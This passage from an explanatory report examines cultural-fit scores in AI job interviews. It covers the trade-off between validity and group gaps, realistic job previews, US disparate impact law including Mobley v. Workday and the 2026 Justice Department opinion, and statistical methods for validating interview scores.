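| 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.43 |

The last row is a poor choice because the one above it has both higher validity and a smaller gap. The other three are Pareto-optimal, meaning no other positive weights would improve either validity or the gap without worsening the other. In 2007 Wilfried De Corte, Filip Lievens and Paul Sackett showed how to calculate all such options for a group of hiring tests, so that an employer can see what it would give up with each one.

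An employer still has to decide how much validity to give up for a smaller gap, but the calculation can make that choice clearer. In the table, raising the weight on ability from 0 to 0.25 adds 0.04 to validity and 0.17 to the gap. Raising it further to 0.63 adds another 0.17 to the gap but only 0.02 to validity. An employer might reasonably accept the first change and reject the second.

Better predictors can also make the trade-off less severe. Sackett and colleagues calculated that removing the mental ability test from a composite of six selection methods lowered its validity from 0.61 to 0.56. With the older estimates, the drop was from 0.66 to 0.46, so employers who believed those figures had a much stronger reason to accept the test's large gap in scores between groups.

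Later researchers applied the same idea to machine learning, where a model may use hundreds of features of an answer instead of a few test scores. In 2023, for example, a team led by Caleb Rottman at HireVue published a method that penalizes group differences while the model is learning. In simplified form, such a model minimizes

prediction error + *λ* × (group gap)².

If *λ* is zero, the model is optimized only for accuracy. Increasing *λ* gives more weight to reducing the gap, even if error rises. The developer can train the model with many values of *λ* and compare the results, as in the table. The comparison should use candidates left out of training, because weights tuned to one sample usually work less well on the next.

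Unrestricted weights can produce scoring rules that no manager could justify to candidates. In the earlier example, giving behavior a weight of 1 and fit a weight of −0.3 would reduce the group gap from 0.20 to 0.07 and validity only from 0.40 to 0.37, but it would mark candidates down for fitting in. A model with hundreds of features could do something equivalent without anyone noticing, so developers should restrict the weights to directions that make sense for the job.

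Lawyers and psychologists also disagree about whether US employers may use group data in this way. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from adjusting test scores, using different cutoffs or otherwise altering test results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Supporters of Pareto weighting argue that it complies because every candidate's answers go through the same formula and nobody's score depends on their group. Critics reply that an employer who picks the formula for its effect on racial groups is still making a decision based on race.

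In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out the results of a promotion exam after seeing how they differed by race. But the Court also said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to everyone. Choosing weights before anyone applies may therefore be easier to defend than changing them once the scores are in. An employer can leave out a fit rating because of its poor incremental validity alone, which avoids most of this dispute.

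### Letting candidates judge fit themselves

Candidates know more than any interviewer about what they value and what they can put up with, but they know much less about the workplace. An employer can give them an accurate account of the job, including its unpleasant parts, so that they can judge the fit themselves before deciding whether to accept. Psychologists call this a realistic job preview.

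Carla might learn from a useful preview that colleagues will criticize her drafts in a document the whole company can read, that new software goes out on two evenings a month, and that clinics call when their bills are wrong. She wouldn't learn any of this from "We're a fast-moving family." She might welcome the criticism but, because of her father, need to know whether she can swap the evenings.

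Research on interests gives a reason to focus on the work itself. In the revised estimates, interests had a validity of 0.24, up from 0.10 in 1998. SIOP attributes the increase to measuring how well a person's interests match a particular job, instead of relating a general interest to performance. The results varied greatly between settings, but candidates who know what the job involves can make this kind of comparison themselves.

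Meta-analyses have generally found that job previews reduce turnover only slightly. One by David Earnest, David Allen and Ronald Landis (2011) suggests that previews work mainly by making the employer seem honest, rather than by screening out people who wouldn't suit the job. Someone who urgently needs a salary may accept the job whatever the preview shows. Strong candidates with other offers may be the first to withdraw, so the employer should also watch who drops out.

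A preview can make a workforce more uniform. If it shows young employees climbing together after work, older candidates and those with children may conclude that the company doesn't want them. The preview should describe tasks, hours, pay and how people work together, and leave out employees' hobbies. Recent hires, and if possible former employees, should check it for accuracy.

An AI interviewer could present the preview and answer questions using facts the employer has approved, referring any other questions to a person. It should do this after the scored questions, because a candidate who has just heard that the company values open criticism will know what to say about a colleague's mistake. The scoring model should not see this part of the conversation, so that Carla can ask about the evening work, and find out whether it would suit her, without losing points.

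## How does US discrimination law treat a fit score?

US employers may select people for cultural fit, but they can break federal law if they use a fit score to cover for deliberate bias, or if the score screens out far more people from one protected group than from another without a good enough business reason. In June 2026 the Justice Department argued that almost any plausible business reason is enough. Federal agencies have stopped enforcing the law against unintentional discrimination of this second kind, but rejected applicants can still sue. In the most closely watched lawsuit over AI hiring, they are suing the software company.

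### Intent and effect

Three federal statutes matter most. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over, and the Americans with Disabilities Act covers disability. The age law has the highest size threshold, 20 employees, so all three apply to Carla's 60-person billing-software company.

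Lawyers call intentional discrimination disparate treatment. If a recruiter gives Carla a low fit rating because he assumes a 51-year-old won't keep up with the team, he is treating her differently because of her age. Disparate impact can occur without intent, when an employer applies the same rule to everyone, the rule disadvantages one group, and the employer can't justify it. A score that rewards people for mentioning climbing and after-work drinks could disadvantage older candidates in this way even if nobody at the company had thought about age.

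The difference also affects what an applicant can recover by winning a lawsuit. Under Title VII, victims of intentional discrimination can ask a jury for compensation for distress and for punitive damages. Together these are capped at $50,000 to $300,000, depending on the employer's size. In a disparate impact case, a judge can order back pay, a job offer or a change in the practice, but not those damages.

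Software makes intent harder to prove, because the employer may not know what drives the scores. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, models changed their decision on the same résumé when the name changed. That looks like disparate treatment, but an employer using such a model might not want that result or know about it. The Supreme Court has not decided how to classify such a case.

### How the rule on unintended effects developed

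The Supreme Court created the disparate impact rule in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers at a higher rate, and neither was significantly related to doing the jobs well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices, not just the motives behind them. An employer could defend a practice by showing that it was related to job performance.

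*Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) limited what evidence an employer could use to show that a test relates to the job. Shortly before its trial, a paper mill hired a psychologist to compare employees' scores on its tests with ratings by their supervisors, who had judged which of two workers did the better job. The Court rejected the study, partly because nobody could tell whether the supervisors had applied "a focused and stable body of criteria". The study also covered mostly experienced white workers in senior jobs, while the mill gave the tests to younger, inexperienced applicants, many of whom were not white.

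A vendor's evidence for a fit score can have the same flaws. The vendor might report that the score correlates with managers' ratings of how well each hire has "worked out". Each manager may have meant something different by that, so the correlation would show only that two vague judgments agree. The billing company would have a better defense if its managers had rated something definite, such as how promptly new hires report faults.

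In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank and Trust* (1988), the Court applied the rule to subjective judgments. Clara Watson, a Black bank employee in Texas, had applied for four promotions and lost each one to a white colleague. The bank had no formal criteria and relied on its supervisors' opinions. The justices reasoned that if only tests and diploma requirements were open to challenge, an employer could escape the rule by adding a subjective interview. However, four of them wrote that employers need not always produce formal validation studies, and recognized that standardized tests can't accurately measure qualities such as loyalty and tact. An employer could make a similar argument about fit, but it would be harder to defend a product that claims to measure fit to the nearest point this way.

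A year later, in a case about an Alaskan salmon cannery, the Court made these claims harder to win by ruling that applicants had to disprove the employer's justification. Congress reversed that in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into Title VII and put the burden of proving the justification on the employer. The Act still requires applicants to identify the particular practice that caused the disparity, unless they can show that the parts of the decision can't be separated for analysis. Applicants might use this exception when a language model combines everything in a transcript into one fit score.

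### One fit score, three steps

A disparate impact claim under the 1991 Act has three steps, which the earlier invented example can help illustrate. In that example, a score for job-related behavior had a validity of 0.40, and adding a fit rating with equal weight lowered it to 0.34. Suppose the billing company uses the combined score to screen 200 women and 200 men, and 32 women and 55 men pass.

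The women have to show that a particular practice caused a disparity. Their impact ratio is 0.58, and if the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 5 times in 1,000. They would probably succeed at this step, because the software applied the same formula to everyone and its records contain every score. The company couldn't defend itself by hiring more women at a later stage to balance the totals, because the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a fair overall result doesn't excuse a discriminatory barrier at an earlier stage.

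**The business reason.** The company must then prove that the score is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Title VII doesn't define these words, and courts have differed on how strictly to read them. The company could defend the behavior score with its job analysis. It would need evidence that fit matters for product managers in particular to defend the fit rating. An average correlation of 0.15 from other workplaces would be weak support.

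Even if the company proves its case, the women can win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact. They could propose using the behavior score alone. If it passed the same 87 people, about 38 would be women and 49 would be men, for an impact ratio of 0.78. This gap could easily be due to chance, and the behavior score predicts performance better alone than combined with the fit rating. The company would struggle to explain why it kept the rating.

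The steps differ for age claims. An employer can defend a practice with a disparate impact on older people by proving that it rests on a "reasonable factor other than age", which is easier to prove than business necessity. The employer doesn't have to show that no better alternative existed. Carla would therefore have a harder case than the women in the example, even if her statistics were equally strong.

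### When does "fit" look like a cover for bias?

In cases about intent, the parties often dispute whether fit was the employer's real reason. Without direct evidence of bias, courts usually use the steps set out in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). The applicant first shows basic facts that suggest discrimination, such as being qualified and losing the job to someone outside the protected group. The employer then gives a legitimate reason for its decision, and the applicant tries to show that this reason is a pretext.

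*Abrams v. Department of Public Safety* (2014) concerned a Black detective in the Connecticut state police who had repeatedly tried to join a unit that processed major crime scenes. The department criticized his report writing, but there was also testimony that supervisors had discussed whether he would fit in and called another candidate a better fit. A federal appeals court held that this wording "just might have been about race" and that a jury should decide whether race was the reason, since it could reasonably conclude that it was.

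Other courts have objected to fit because it explains too little. In *Patrick v. Ridge* (2004), an age discrimination case, an appeals court held that calling a candidate not "sufficiently suited" to a job was too vague to count as a reason. The same court reached a similar conclusion about an interview score in *Alvarado v. Texas Rangers* (2007). The Texas state police had rejected a woman for an investigator's job because of her low score, but did not explain how the interviewers had arrived at it. An employer that can produce only an AI's fit score, such as 62 out of 100, may have the same problem.

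Subjective judgments can be lawful reasons for rejecting an applicant. In *Chapman v. AI Transport* (2000), a company said it had rejected a 61-year-old man partly because he interviewed poorly. The appeals court accepted this explanation because the interviewer could give a clear and reasonably specific factual basis for his opinion. The court said that "I did not like his appearance" might not be enough to reject a sales clerk, but that uncombed hair and dandruff on the shoulders would be. By this standard, "Carla was not a culture fit" is a poor explanation, while "Carla described finding a billing error and telling nobody" is a good one if it is true.

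A rating scale doesn't prevent pretext either. In *Dunlap v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2008), a Black boilermaker with some 20 years of experience was rejected after a scored interview. The interviewers had given him lower marks than white applicants for similar answers and altered the score sheets. The appeals court upheld the finding of intentional discrimination but rejected the disparate impact claim, because he hadn't shown that the employer used the same practices in its other hiring. With an AI interviewer, disparate impact may be easier to prove and intent harder, because the system applies one procedure to thousands of people and leaves no altered score sheets to suggest a motive.

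### The 1978 Uniform Guidelines

Four federal agencies jointly adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978 to tell employers how the government would judge their tests. The guidelines cover any procedure used in hiring decisions, including interviews. Under the four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, their term for disparate impact. A score with a ratio of 0.81 can still be unlawful, because the agencies can also act on a smaller difference if it is statistically and practically significant. They can disregard a larger difference if it rests on only a few people.

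If a procedure has an adverse impact, the Guidelines expect the employer to validate it. There are three routes:

| Route | What the employer must show | Problem for a fit rating |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion-related | Scores predict or correlate with important work behavior | The outcome may be another vague opinion |
| Content | The procedure is a representative sample of important parts of the job | Fit is a general trait, not a task |
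| Construct | Scores measure a characteristic that is important for success in the job | The employer must first define fit and show that it matters |

The content route suits the question about finding a fault in a colleague's work, because the job includes finding such faults. The Guidelines rule out the content route for traits such as personality, judgment and leadership, and probably for a general fit rating too. They also bar employers from assuming that a test is valid because of its name, its promotional literature or its seller's credentials. A product called a "cultural fit score" would still need evidence that it measures something the job requires.

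The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the main agency that enforces these laws, plans to withdraw its version of the Guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the agency projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. In October the White House was reviewing the rescission, which Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* described as bringing the agency close to withdrawal. By early December there was no sign that the EEOC had published a final rule, though it could still do so at any time. According to the agency's summary, the change would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines. A separate proposal would end the requirement to keep validation records and data by race, sex and ethnicity.

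The rescission is part of a broader withdrawal of EEOC guidance. The agency withdrew its guidelines on affirmative action in July, and *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) reports that it voted in October to withdraw its advice on screening applicants with criminal histories. Without the Uniform Guidelines, employers would lose an officially recognized way to prove that a test is job-related, but they could still have to prove it. Courts may also keep using the Guidelines' principles, which reflect Supreme Court decisions and decades of research on testing.

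### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department published the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's approach, including the Guidelines, is unconstitutional.

The office first argues that nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others, so an employer that fears being sued over statistics will be tempted to adjust its hiring by race. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the case about the discarded promotion exam. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and the office reasons that the government therefore can't pressure private employers to do it either. The office reads the statute narrowly, as a way to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination,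 rather than declaring it void. It relies on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act similarly.

The narrower reading would change each step of a claim:

| Step | Under the 1991 Act as usually understood | Under the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity | Applicants show that a particular practice caused it | The same, with robust proof of causation throughout the case |
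| Business reason | The employer proves the practice is job-related and necessary | Practices are presumed job-related, and a rational or helpful purpose is enough |
| Alternative | Applicants identify an equally effective practice with less impact | Applicants lose if its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable |

The office lists aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores among the practices it presumes to be job-related. It doesn't mention AI or cultural fit. But it would allow liability only for irrational or arbitrary practices with "no plausible job-relatedness", and an employer could probably argue plausibly that almost any definition of fit is job-related.

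The women in the invented example might still win at the third step under this reading. The company already has the behavior score, so dropping the fit rating would cost nothing and would improve the prediction. The company's best reply would be that it has too little data to show that the behavior score works as well on its own. A company that used only a fit rating would be much safer under the opinion. It could object that replacing the rating would require a job analysis and new questions, and the office considers cost and other burdens when deciding whether an alternative is equally effective.

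The office also argues that the Guidelines' paperwork goes well beyond what Title VII requires, counting 34 essential items of documentation for criterion-related validation, 19 for content and 25 for construct. This complaint has some force, since a 60-person company would struggle to produce such a study. That is a reason to accept simpler evidence, but it doesn't explain why an employer should need almost none.

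Former EEOC leaders, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a reply on July 1, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarizes. They point out that Title VII has always prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, wording that refers to effects. They object that the opinion relies heavily on Justice Antonin Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, and neglects how the majority reconciled the two kinds of discrimination. They also consider *Callais* a poor guide because it concerned the deliberate use of race in drawing electoral districts.

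They also warn that the opinion would let employers use AI screening tools without checking them against the job's requirements. They call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers examine automated decisions. The National Women's Law Center (2026) objects that the opinion disregards more than 50 years of settled law and what Congress intended in 1991.

The presumption that practices are job-related is the hardest part of the opinion to reconcile with the statute. Congress required the employer to demonstrate job-relatedness specifically to reverse a ruling that had put that burden on workers. The office takes much of its more lenient standard from a 2015 housing case under a different statute. Its constitutional concern is more serious, because the Supreme Court has warned that liability based on statistics alone could push employers toward quotas. But a plaintiff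 under the 1991 Act can't win on statistics alone, since the employer has a chance to justify the practice.

Disparate impact law also protects majority groups, a point for which the office relies on *Griggs*. Men could base a claim on a shortlist that favored women as much as the AI's did in the trial by Avery and colleagues. The office's opinion also rules out racial diversity as a business reason for a practice.

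### Who can still bring a claim?

The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind courts. *Griggs* and the 1991 Act remain in force until the Supreme Court or Congress changes them. Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) see the opinion as groundwork for asking the Court to reconsider *Griggs*.

Federal agencies had largely stopped enforcing disparate impact rules before the opinion appeared. An April 2025 executive order told them to stop, and the EEOC had done so by June 4, 2026, when it issued a national enforcement plan prioritizing intentional discrimination. National Law Review's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026) notes that private applicants can still sue under federal law and that many states have their own disparate impact rules. Some states have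 recently strengthened theirs in response to the federal retreat, and some jurisdictions require audits or notices for automated hiring tools.

Private lawsuits don't fully replace a public agency. Carla would know that the company had rejected her, but not how the software had scored other people over 40. The EEOC can investigate an employer and demand its records, while Carla would have to find a lawyer and sue before she could ask for them.

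### What courts have decided in Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday denies that its tools discriminate, and no court has found that they do. The rulings so far concern which claims can proceed, and at this stage judges generally assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true.

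Title VII and the age and disability discrimination laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that a vendor can be such an agent, and so can be liable, if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting candidates. This applies whether a person or a program carries out the function. Otherwise, she reasoned, an employer could avoid the law by buying software to do what a human contractor couldn't lawfully do.

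She distinguished Workday's alleged role from that of a spreadsheet maker. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker takes no part in the decision. Under this reasoning, the maker of an AI interviewer that ranks candidates by fit is at much greater risk of liability than one whose software only records answers for a recruiter to judge.

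Judge Lin allowed the disparate impact claims to continue but dismissed the intentional discrimination claims. She held that even if Workday knew about the effects of its tools, as Mobley argued, that didn't mean it intended them. She also ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because it didn't find candidates for employers. The EEOC had supported Mobley against Workday's motion to dismiss, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). A year later, the executive order directed the agency to abandon disparate impact, the theory most of his case depends on.

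The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 2025) let Mobley invite other people to join the age claim. The group covers applicants aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020, and were "denied employment recommendations". Workday suggested that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. Judge Lin replied that widespread alleged discrimination was no reason to withhold notice. The test at this stage is lenient, and meeting it only means that eligible people are told about the case. Workday can later ask her to break up the group if the evidence shows that its members' situations differ too much.

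Workday argued that it doesn't recommend anyone. It said that one feature compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and labels the match from "strong" to "low", and that customers can switch it off. Judge Lin answered that software can take part in a decision without rejecting anyone automatically. The plaintiffs also allege that another feature, which connects employers to pymetrics, relies on models trained only on a company's current employees and so builds a uniform workforce. This claim raises the attraction-selection-attrition worry. Workday's lawyers said that the feature only links customers to other companies' AI.

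On March 6, 2026, Judge Lin held that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the age law, according to HR Dive (2026). Two federal appeals courts, whose territory includes Illinois and Florida, have held that applicants cannot. Carla could therefore bring such a federal claim before Judge Lin in California, but not in Chicago or Miami unless those appeals courts or the Supreme Court changed the rule. In July, Judge Lin refused to let Workday appeal the question immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

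The March ruling also dismissed the disability claim of a plaintiff with asthma who had survived cancer, because the complaint did not explain how the software could have disadvantaged her. Her amended complaint alleges that such tools can detect signs of illness in employment gaps and medical leave. Bussing, a lawyer who analyzed the ruling in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, doubted that software could infer cancer or asthma from an application, but expected similar arguments to succeed in cases with different facts. A fit score that treats an employment gap as a lack of commitment could raise the same issue.

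On June 22, Judge Lin let the plaintiffs' claims under California's discrimination law go ahead, even for people who live outside the state. The plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. In *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain that she treated the company as directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are also liable. If this ruling stands, vendors based in California could face claims under California law from applicants across the country, regardless of how federal policy on disparate impact changes.

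The plaintiffs may struggle to get the data they need. On May 29 another judge in the case ruled that Workday could withhold the results of its bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She held that Workday had not waived this protection by saying publicly that it tests for bias. She also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because it had no legal right to obtain the data on demand, according to Maatman and colleagues in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. But she ordered Workday to produce reports on the makeup of its own workforce, since it uses the same tools to hire.

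### Claims that don't depend on disparate impact

Applicants have also challenged hiring software under other laws. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in 2026, the plaintiffs allege that the vendor collected information about them from unverified outside sources without their knowledge and ranked them by "likelihood of success". They argue that these rankings are consumer reports, like credit reports or background checks. If a court agrees, applicants could have a right to see their reports and dispute mistakes, and the plaintiffs would not have to prove discrimination. A fit score built partly from a candidate's social media could raise the same issue, though a score based only on interview answers is further from these allegations.

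In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and other groups filed a complaint about an automated video interview on HireVue's platform. It alleges that a deaf Indigenous woman who worked for the software company Intuit had to complete the interview when she applied for a promotion, that she asked for human captioning and did not get it, and that feedback after her rejection advised her to practice active listening. Intuit and HireVue deny the allegations, and HireVue says Intuit did not use its AI scoring for this interview. Disability law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for applicants, so a company may have to offer captioning or another interview format even if its scores are valid and its impact ratios are close to 1.

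## How can an employer test whether an interview score is valid?

The most direct test is to score applicants, hire without looking at the scores, and check months later whether the high scorers did better. Few employers hire enough people to do this alone. If a score's correlation with performance is 0.15, the average that Arthur and colleagues found for fit, it takes about 347 hires to detect it reliably. Smaller employers have to use evidence from similar jobs elsewhere and add simpler checks, which can show that a score is bad but not that it is good.

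The professional standards for validating selection procedures are older than AI interviewers. The American Psychological Association approved the fifth edition of SIOP's *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* in August 2018. SIOP (2024) stated that the *Principles* apply to every selection procedure, including those that use AI. In its 2023 recommendations on AI-based assessments, SIOP asked for much the same evidence as for any other test: scores should be fair, predict a relevant outcome, and stay consistent when someone is reassessed, and developers should document how they built the assessment.

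### A validation study, step by step

Before scoring anyone, the employer writes down what it expects the score to predict. Carla's billing-software company might write: "Six months after new hires start, colleagues will report that those who scored higher on the question about a colleague's mistake raise problems sooner." The employer also fixes the number of hires, the calculation, and the exact model, prompt and questions. The choice of outcome matters legally because, as Arthur and colleagues point out, the Uniform Guidelines recognize job performance and length of service as outcomes for validating a test, but don't list work attitudes. A vendor's evidence that its fit score predicts job satisfaction would therefore give an employer little protection in court.

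Next, the software scores every applicant, but nobody who makes hiring decisions sees the scores. Recruiters decide as they did before. If the company hired only high scorers, it would never learn how low scorers would have done in the job. Managers may resist this step, because the company is paying for a score it doesn't use.

The company then waits until it can judge the new hires' work. It needs a rule for those who leave early, such as counting dismissal as a poor outcome. Otherwise the worst hires may drop out of the study before anyone rates them.

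The people who rate performance must not know the scores either. A supervisor who knows that a new hire scored 92 may give her better assignments and excuse her mistakes, so the score would predict a rating that it had helped to produce. After collecting the ratings, the company calculates the correlation it chose at the start and reports it with its margin of error.

A faster option is to interview current employees, whose performance the company already knows. *Psychometric properties of automated video interview competency assessments*, written mostly by HireVue staff, used both designs. In one sample, 259 call-center employees took the interview, and the researchers compared their scores with customer satisfaction surveys. In another, maintenance workers answered a question about safety before they were hired, and supervisors rated them three months into the job. Current employees have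 no job at stake in the interview, so they may answer differently from applicants.

### How many hires does it take?

The number of hires needed to detect a correlation *r* is roughly

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) / atanh(*r*))² + 3.

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the correlation if it exists, which is called 80% power. Atanh, found on most scientific calculators, converts a correlation to a scale on which the margin of error depends only on the sample size. For *r* = 0.15, atanh gives 0.151, so *n* is about 347. Detecting the uncorrected average of 0.12, which is closer to what an employer would see in its own data, would require about 540 hires.

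These figures assume that the company ignored the score when hiring. Suppose instead that it hired only the top fifth of scorers. If *c* is the cutoff in standard units and *p* the share of applicants above it, the average score of those hired is *m* = φ(*c*)/*p*, where φ(*c*) is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff. The spread of their scores, as a fraction of the spread among all applicants, is

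*u* = √(1 + *cm* − *m*²).

For the top fifth, *c* is 0.84, *m* is 1.40 and *u* is 0.47, so the scores of those hired are less than half as spread out as those of all applicants. The correlation that remains visible among them is

*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²),

which turns 0.15 into 0.07. Because the required number grows roughly with the inverse square of the correlation, halving the correlation more than quadruples it.

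| Correlation among all applicants | Hires needed if the company ignores the score | Correlation visible in the top fifth | Hires needed from the top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 347 | 0.07 | 1,565 |
| 0.24 | 134 | 0.11 | 593 |
| 0.40 | 47 | 0.20 | 194 |

Correcting for range restriction can remove the bias in such a study, but it can't restore the lost precision. If an employer hired 347 people from the top fifth of scores and observed a correlation of 0.07, the corrected estimate would be 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.36. If it hired 347 people regardless of score, the interval around the same estimate would run from 0.05 to 0.25.

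If the billing company hires ten people a year, it would need about 35 years to test a fit score of average validity, even if it never used the score to choose whom to hire. With only 30 hires, a true correlation of 0.15 has only about a 12% chance of reaching statistical significance. The observed correlation would have to exceed 0.36, more than double the true value, so small studies that find a significant result exaggerate the score's validity.

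A vendor can pool its clients to get a large enough sample. HireVue's study combined 1,124 people at five employers. The correlations with performance ranged from 0.20 to 0.27 and averaged 0.24, with a margin of error of about 0.06. The researchers calculated a correlation within each employer and then averaged them, which is the right way to pool. If a vendor instead calculates one correlation across everyone, a client whose people score high and whose managers give generous ratings can create a correlation even though the score predicts nothing within any company.

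The buyer should ask for every client's result, including the disappointing ones. If 20 clients each test a worthless score on 30 hires, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will find a significant positive correlation.

Pooling data across companies works better for behavior scores than for fit scores. Reporting a fault promptly means much the same thing at two software companies, so evidence from one is relevant to the other. But a score for fit with a blunt company measures something different from a score for fit with a polite one, even if both come from the same product. Pooling fit scores could show that the vendor's method tends to work, but not that it works for a particular culture.

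A small employer can also borrow a validation study from another organization. The Uniform Guidelines allow this if job analyses show that people in both jobs do substantially the same major tasks. But employers have few studies of fit to borrow. Arthur and colleagues cite a 2001 meta-analysis suggesting that highly structured interviews about organizational fit may predict job performance, but it found only four such studies.

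### What can an employer learn without outcome data?

Content evidence links the interview to the job. Experienced product managers might confirm that spotting faults is important in their work, that the question asks about it, and that the rating scale's five levels run from worse conduct to better. This makes the question reasonable to ask, but it doesn't show that the software applies the scale correctly, that candidates did what they describe, or that people who score 5 do better work than people who score 4. An employer with only content evidence has better grounds for rejecting a candidate who described hiding a fault than for ranking a 4.2 above a 4.0.

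The employer can test whether the software applies the scale by writing answers with a known correct order and having the software score them. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* did this with résumés, constructing pairs in which one candidate was clearly better qualified for the job. Many language models could not consistently pick that candidate. When two candidates were equally qualified, the models did not reliably decline to choose.

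An employer could use Carla's answer about the missing setup fee in the same way. It earned a 5 partly because she said she checked the page the next day. With that sentence removed, the answer should get a 4 on the scale. If the software still gives it a 5, the score doesn't depend on the follow-up. If the score falls to 2, the length of the answer may be affecting it.

The test set should include incomplete answers, which are different from bad ones. *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) tested software that could advance a candidate, reject the candidate or defer the decision. In the final round, a version that classified the evidence in each answer made 200 decisions to advance or reject. Nine differed from the reference judgments, and seven of these involved answers written to omit necessary information. In six of them, the software advanced a candidate when it should have deferred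 or rejected. The answers were synthetic and the reference judgments came mostly from AI, so the exact rates may not carry over to real interviews.

Real candidates often give incomplete answers too. *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, which tested a chatbot interviewer, found that short answers with little context can make scoring less accurate. A low score for someone who answers as briefly as Carla may therefore mean the interviewer should have asked another question.

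### Does the same answer get the same score?

The easiest check is to score the same transcript several times. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) had nine models rate ten sample interview answers, with 10 to 50 repetitions each. It measured reliability as the share of the variation in ratings that reflects differences between answers. Reliability ranged from 0.16 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.85 for GPT-5.4-pro.

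All ten answers came from a popular interview guide, so they probably differed less in quality than real applicants' answers would, which lowers these figures. GPT-5.4-mini got only 0.34, but it gave almost every answer the same average rating, so there was little difference between answers to detect. Across all the models, 77% of ratings were "Leaning Hire", and none was "No Hire". An employer should therefore check the spread of scores as well as their consistency, because software that gives everyone a 3 is perfectly repeatable but useless for choosing between applicants.

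Averaging several runs reduces the noise. If one run has reliability *R*, the average of *k* runs has reliability

*kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*).

With a single-run reliability of *R* = 0.34, the average of five runs has a reliability of 0.72. Validity is proportional to the square root of reliability, so noise lowers it. If a noise-free version of the score had a validity of 0.40, a single run would have a validity of 0.23 and the average of five would have 0.34. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that appears in every run.

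Scores also vary with the prompt and the choice of model. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how much of the variation comes from each source, so a developer can tell whether to add runs, prompts or models. The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies this method to language models' ratings of how appropriately language learners express themselves.

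Repeating the interview is a harder test than rescoring a transcript, because candidates choose new examples and have good and bad days. When people in HireVue's study interviewed twice, about six weeks apart on average, their two scores for the same skill correlated at 0.72.

Employers should also check whether rewording an answer without changing its substance changes the score. Early in his project, Alsayed compared 27 sets of three answers that an AI judge considered equivalent. The basic scoring method gave all three versions the same recommendation in 23 sets, and a method that first classified the evidence did so in 25. In one of the other two sets, about duplicate orders, the second method advanced one version and rejected the other two.

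It is hard to rewrite an answer without changing its substance. In the final round, the AI judge rated only 46 of 72 sets equivalent, so a person should check the rewrites before concluding that the scoring is at fault. Consistency is a poor guide to accuracy. In the same round, a rule that deferred every set with inconsistent recommendations withheld 11 decisions, 10 of which matched the reference judgments.

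### What is the score measuring?

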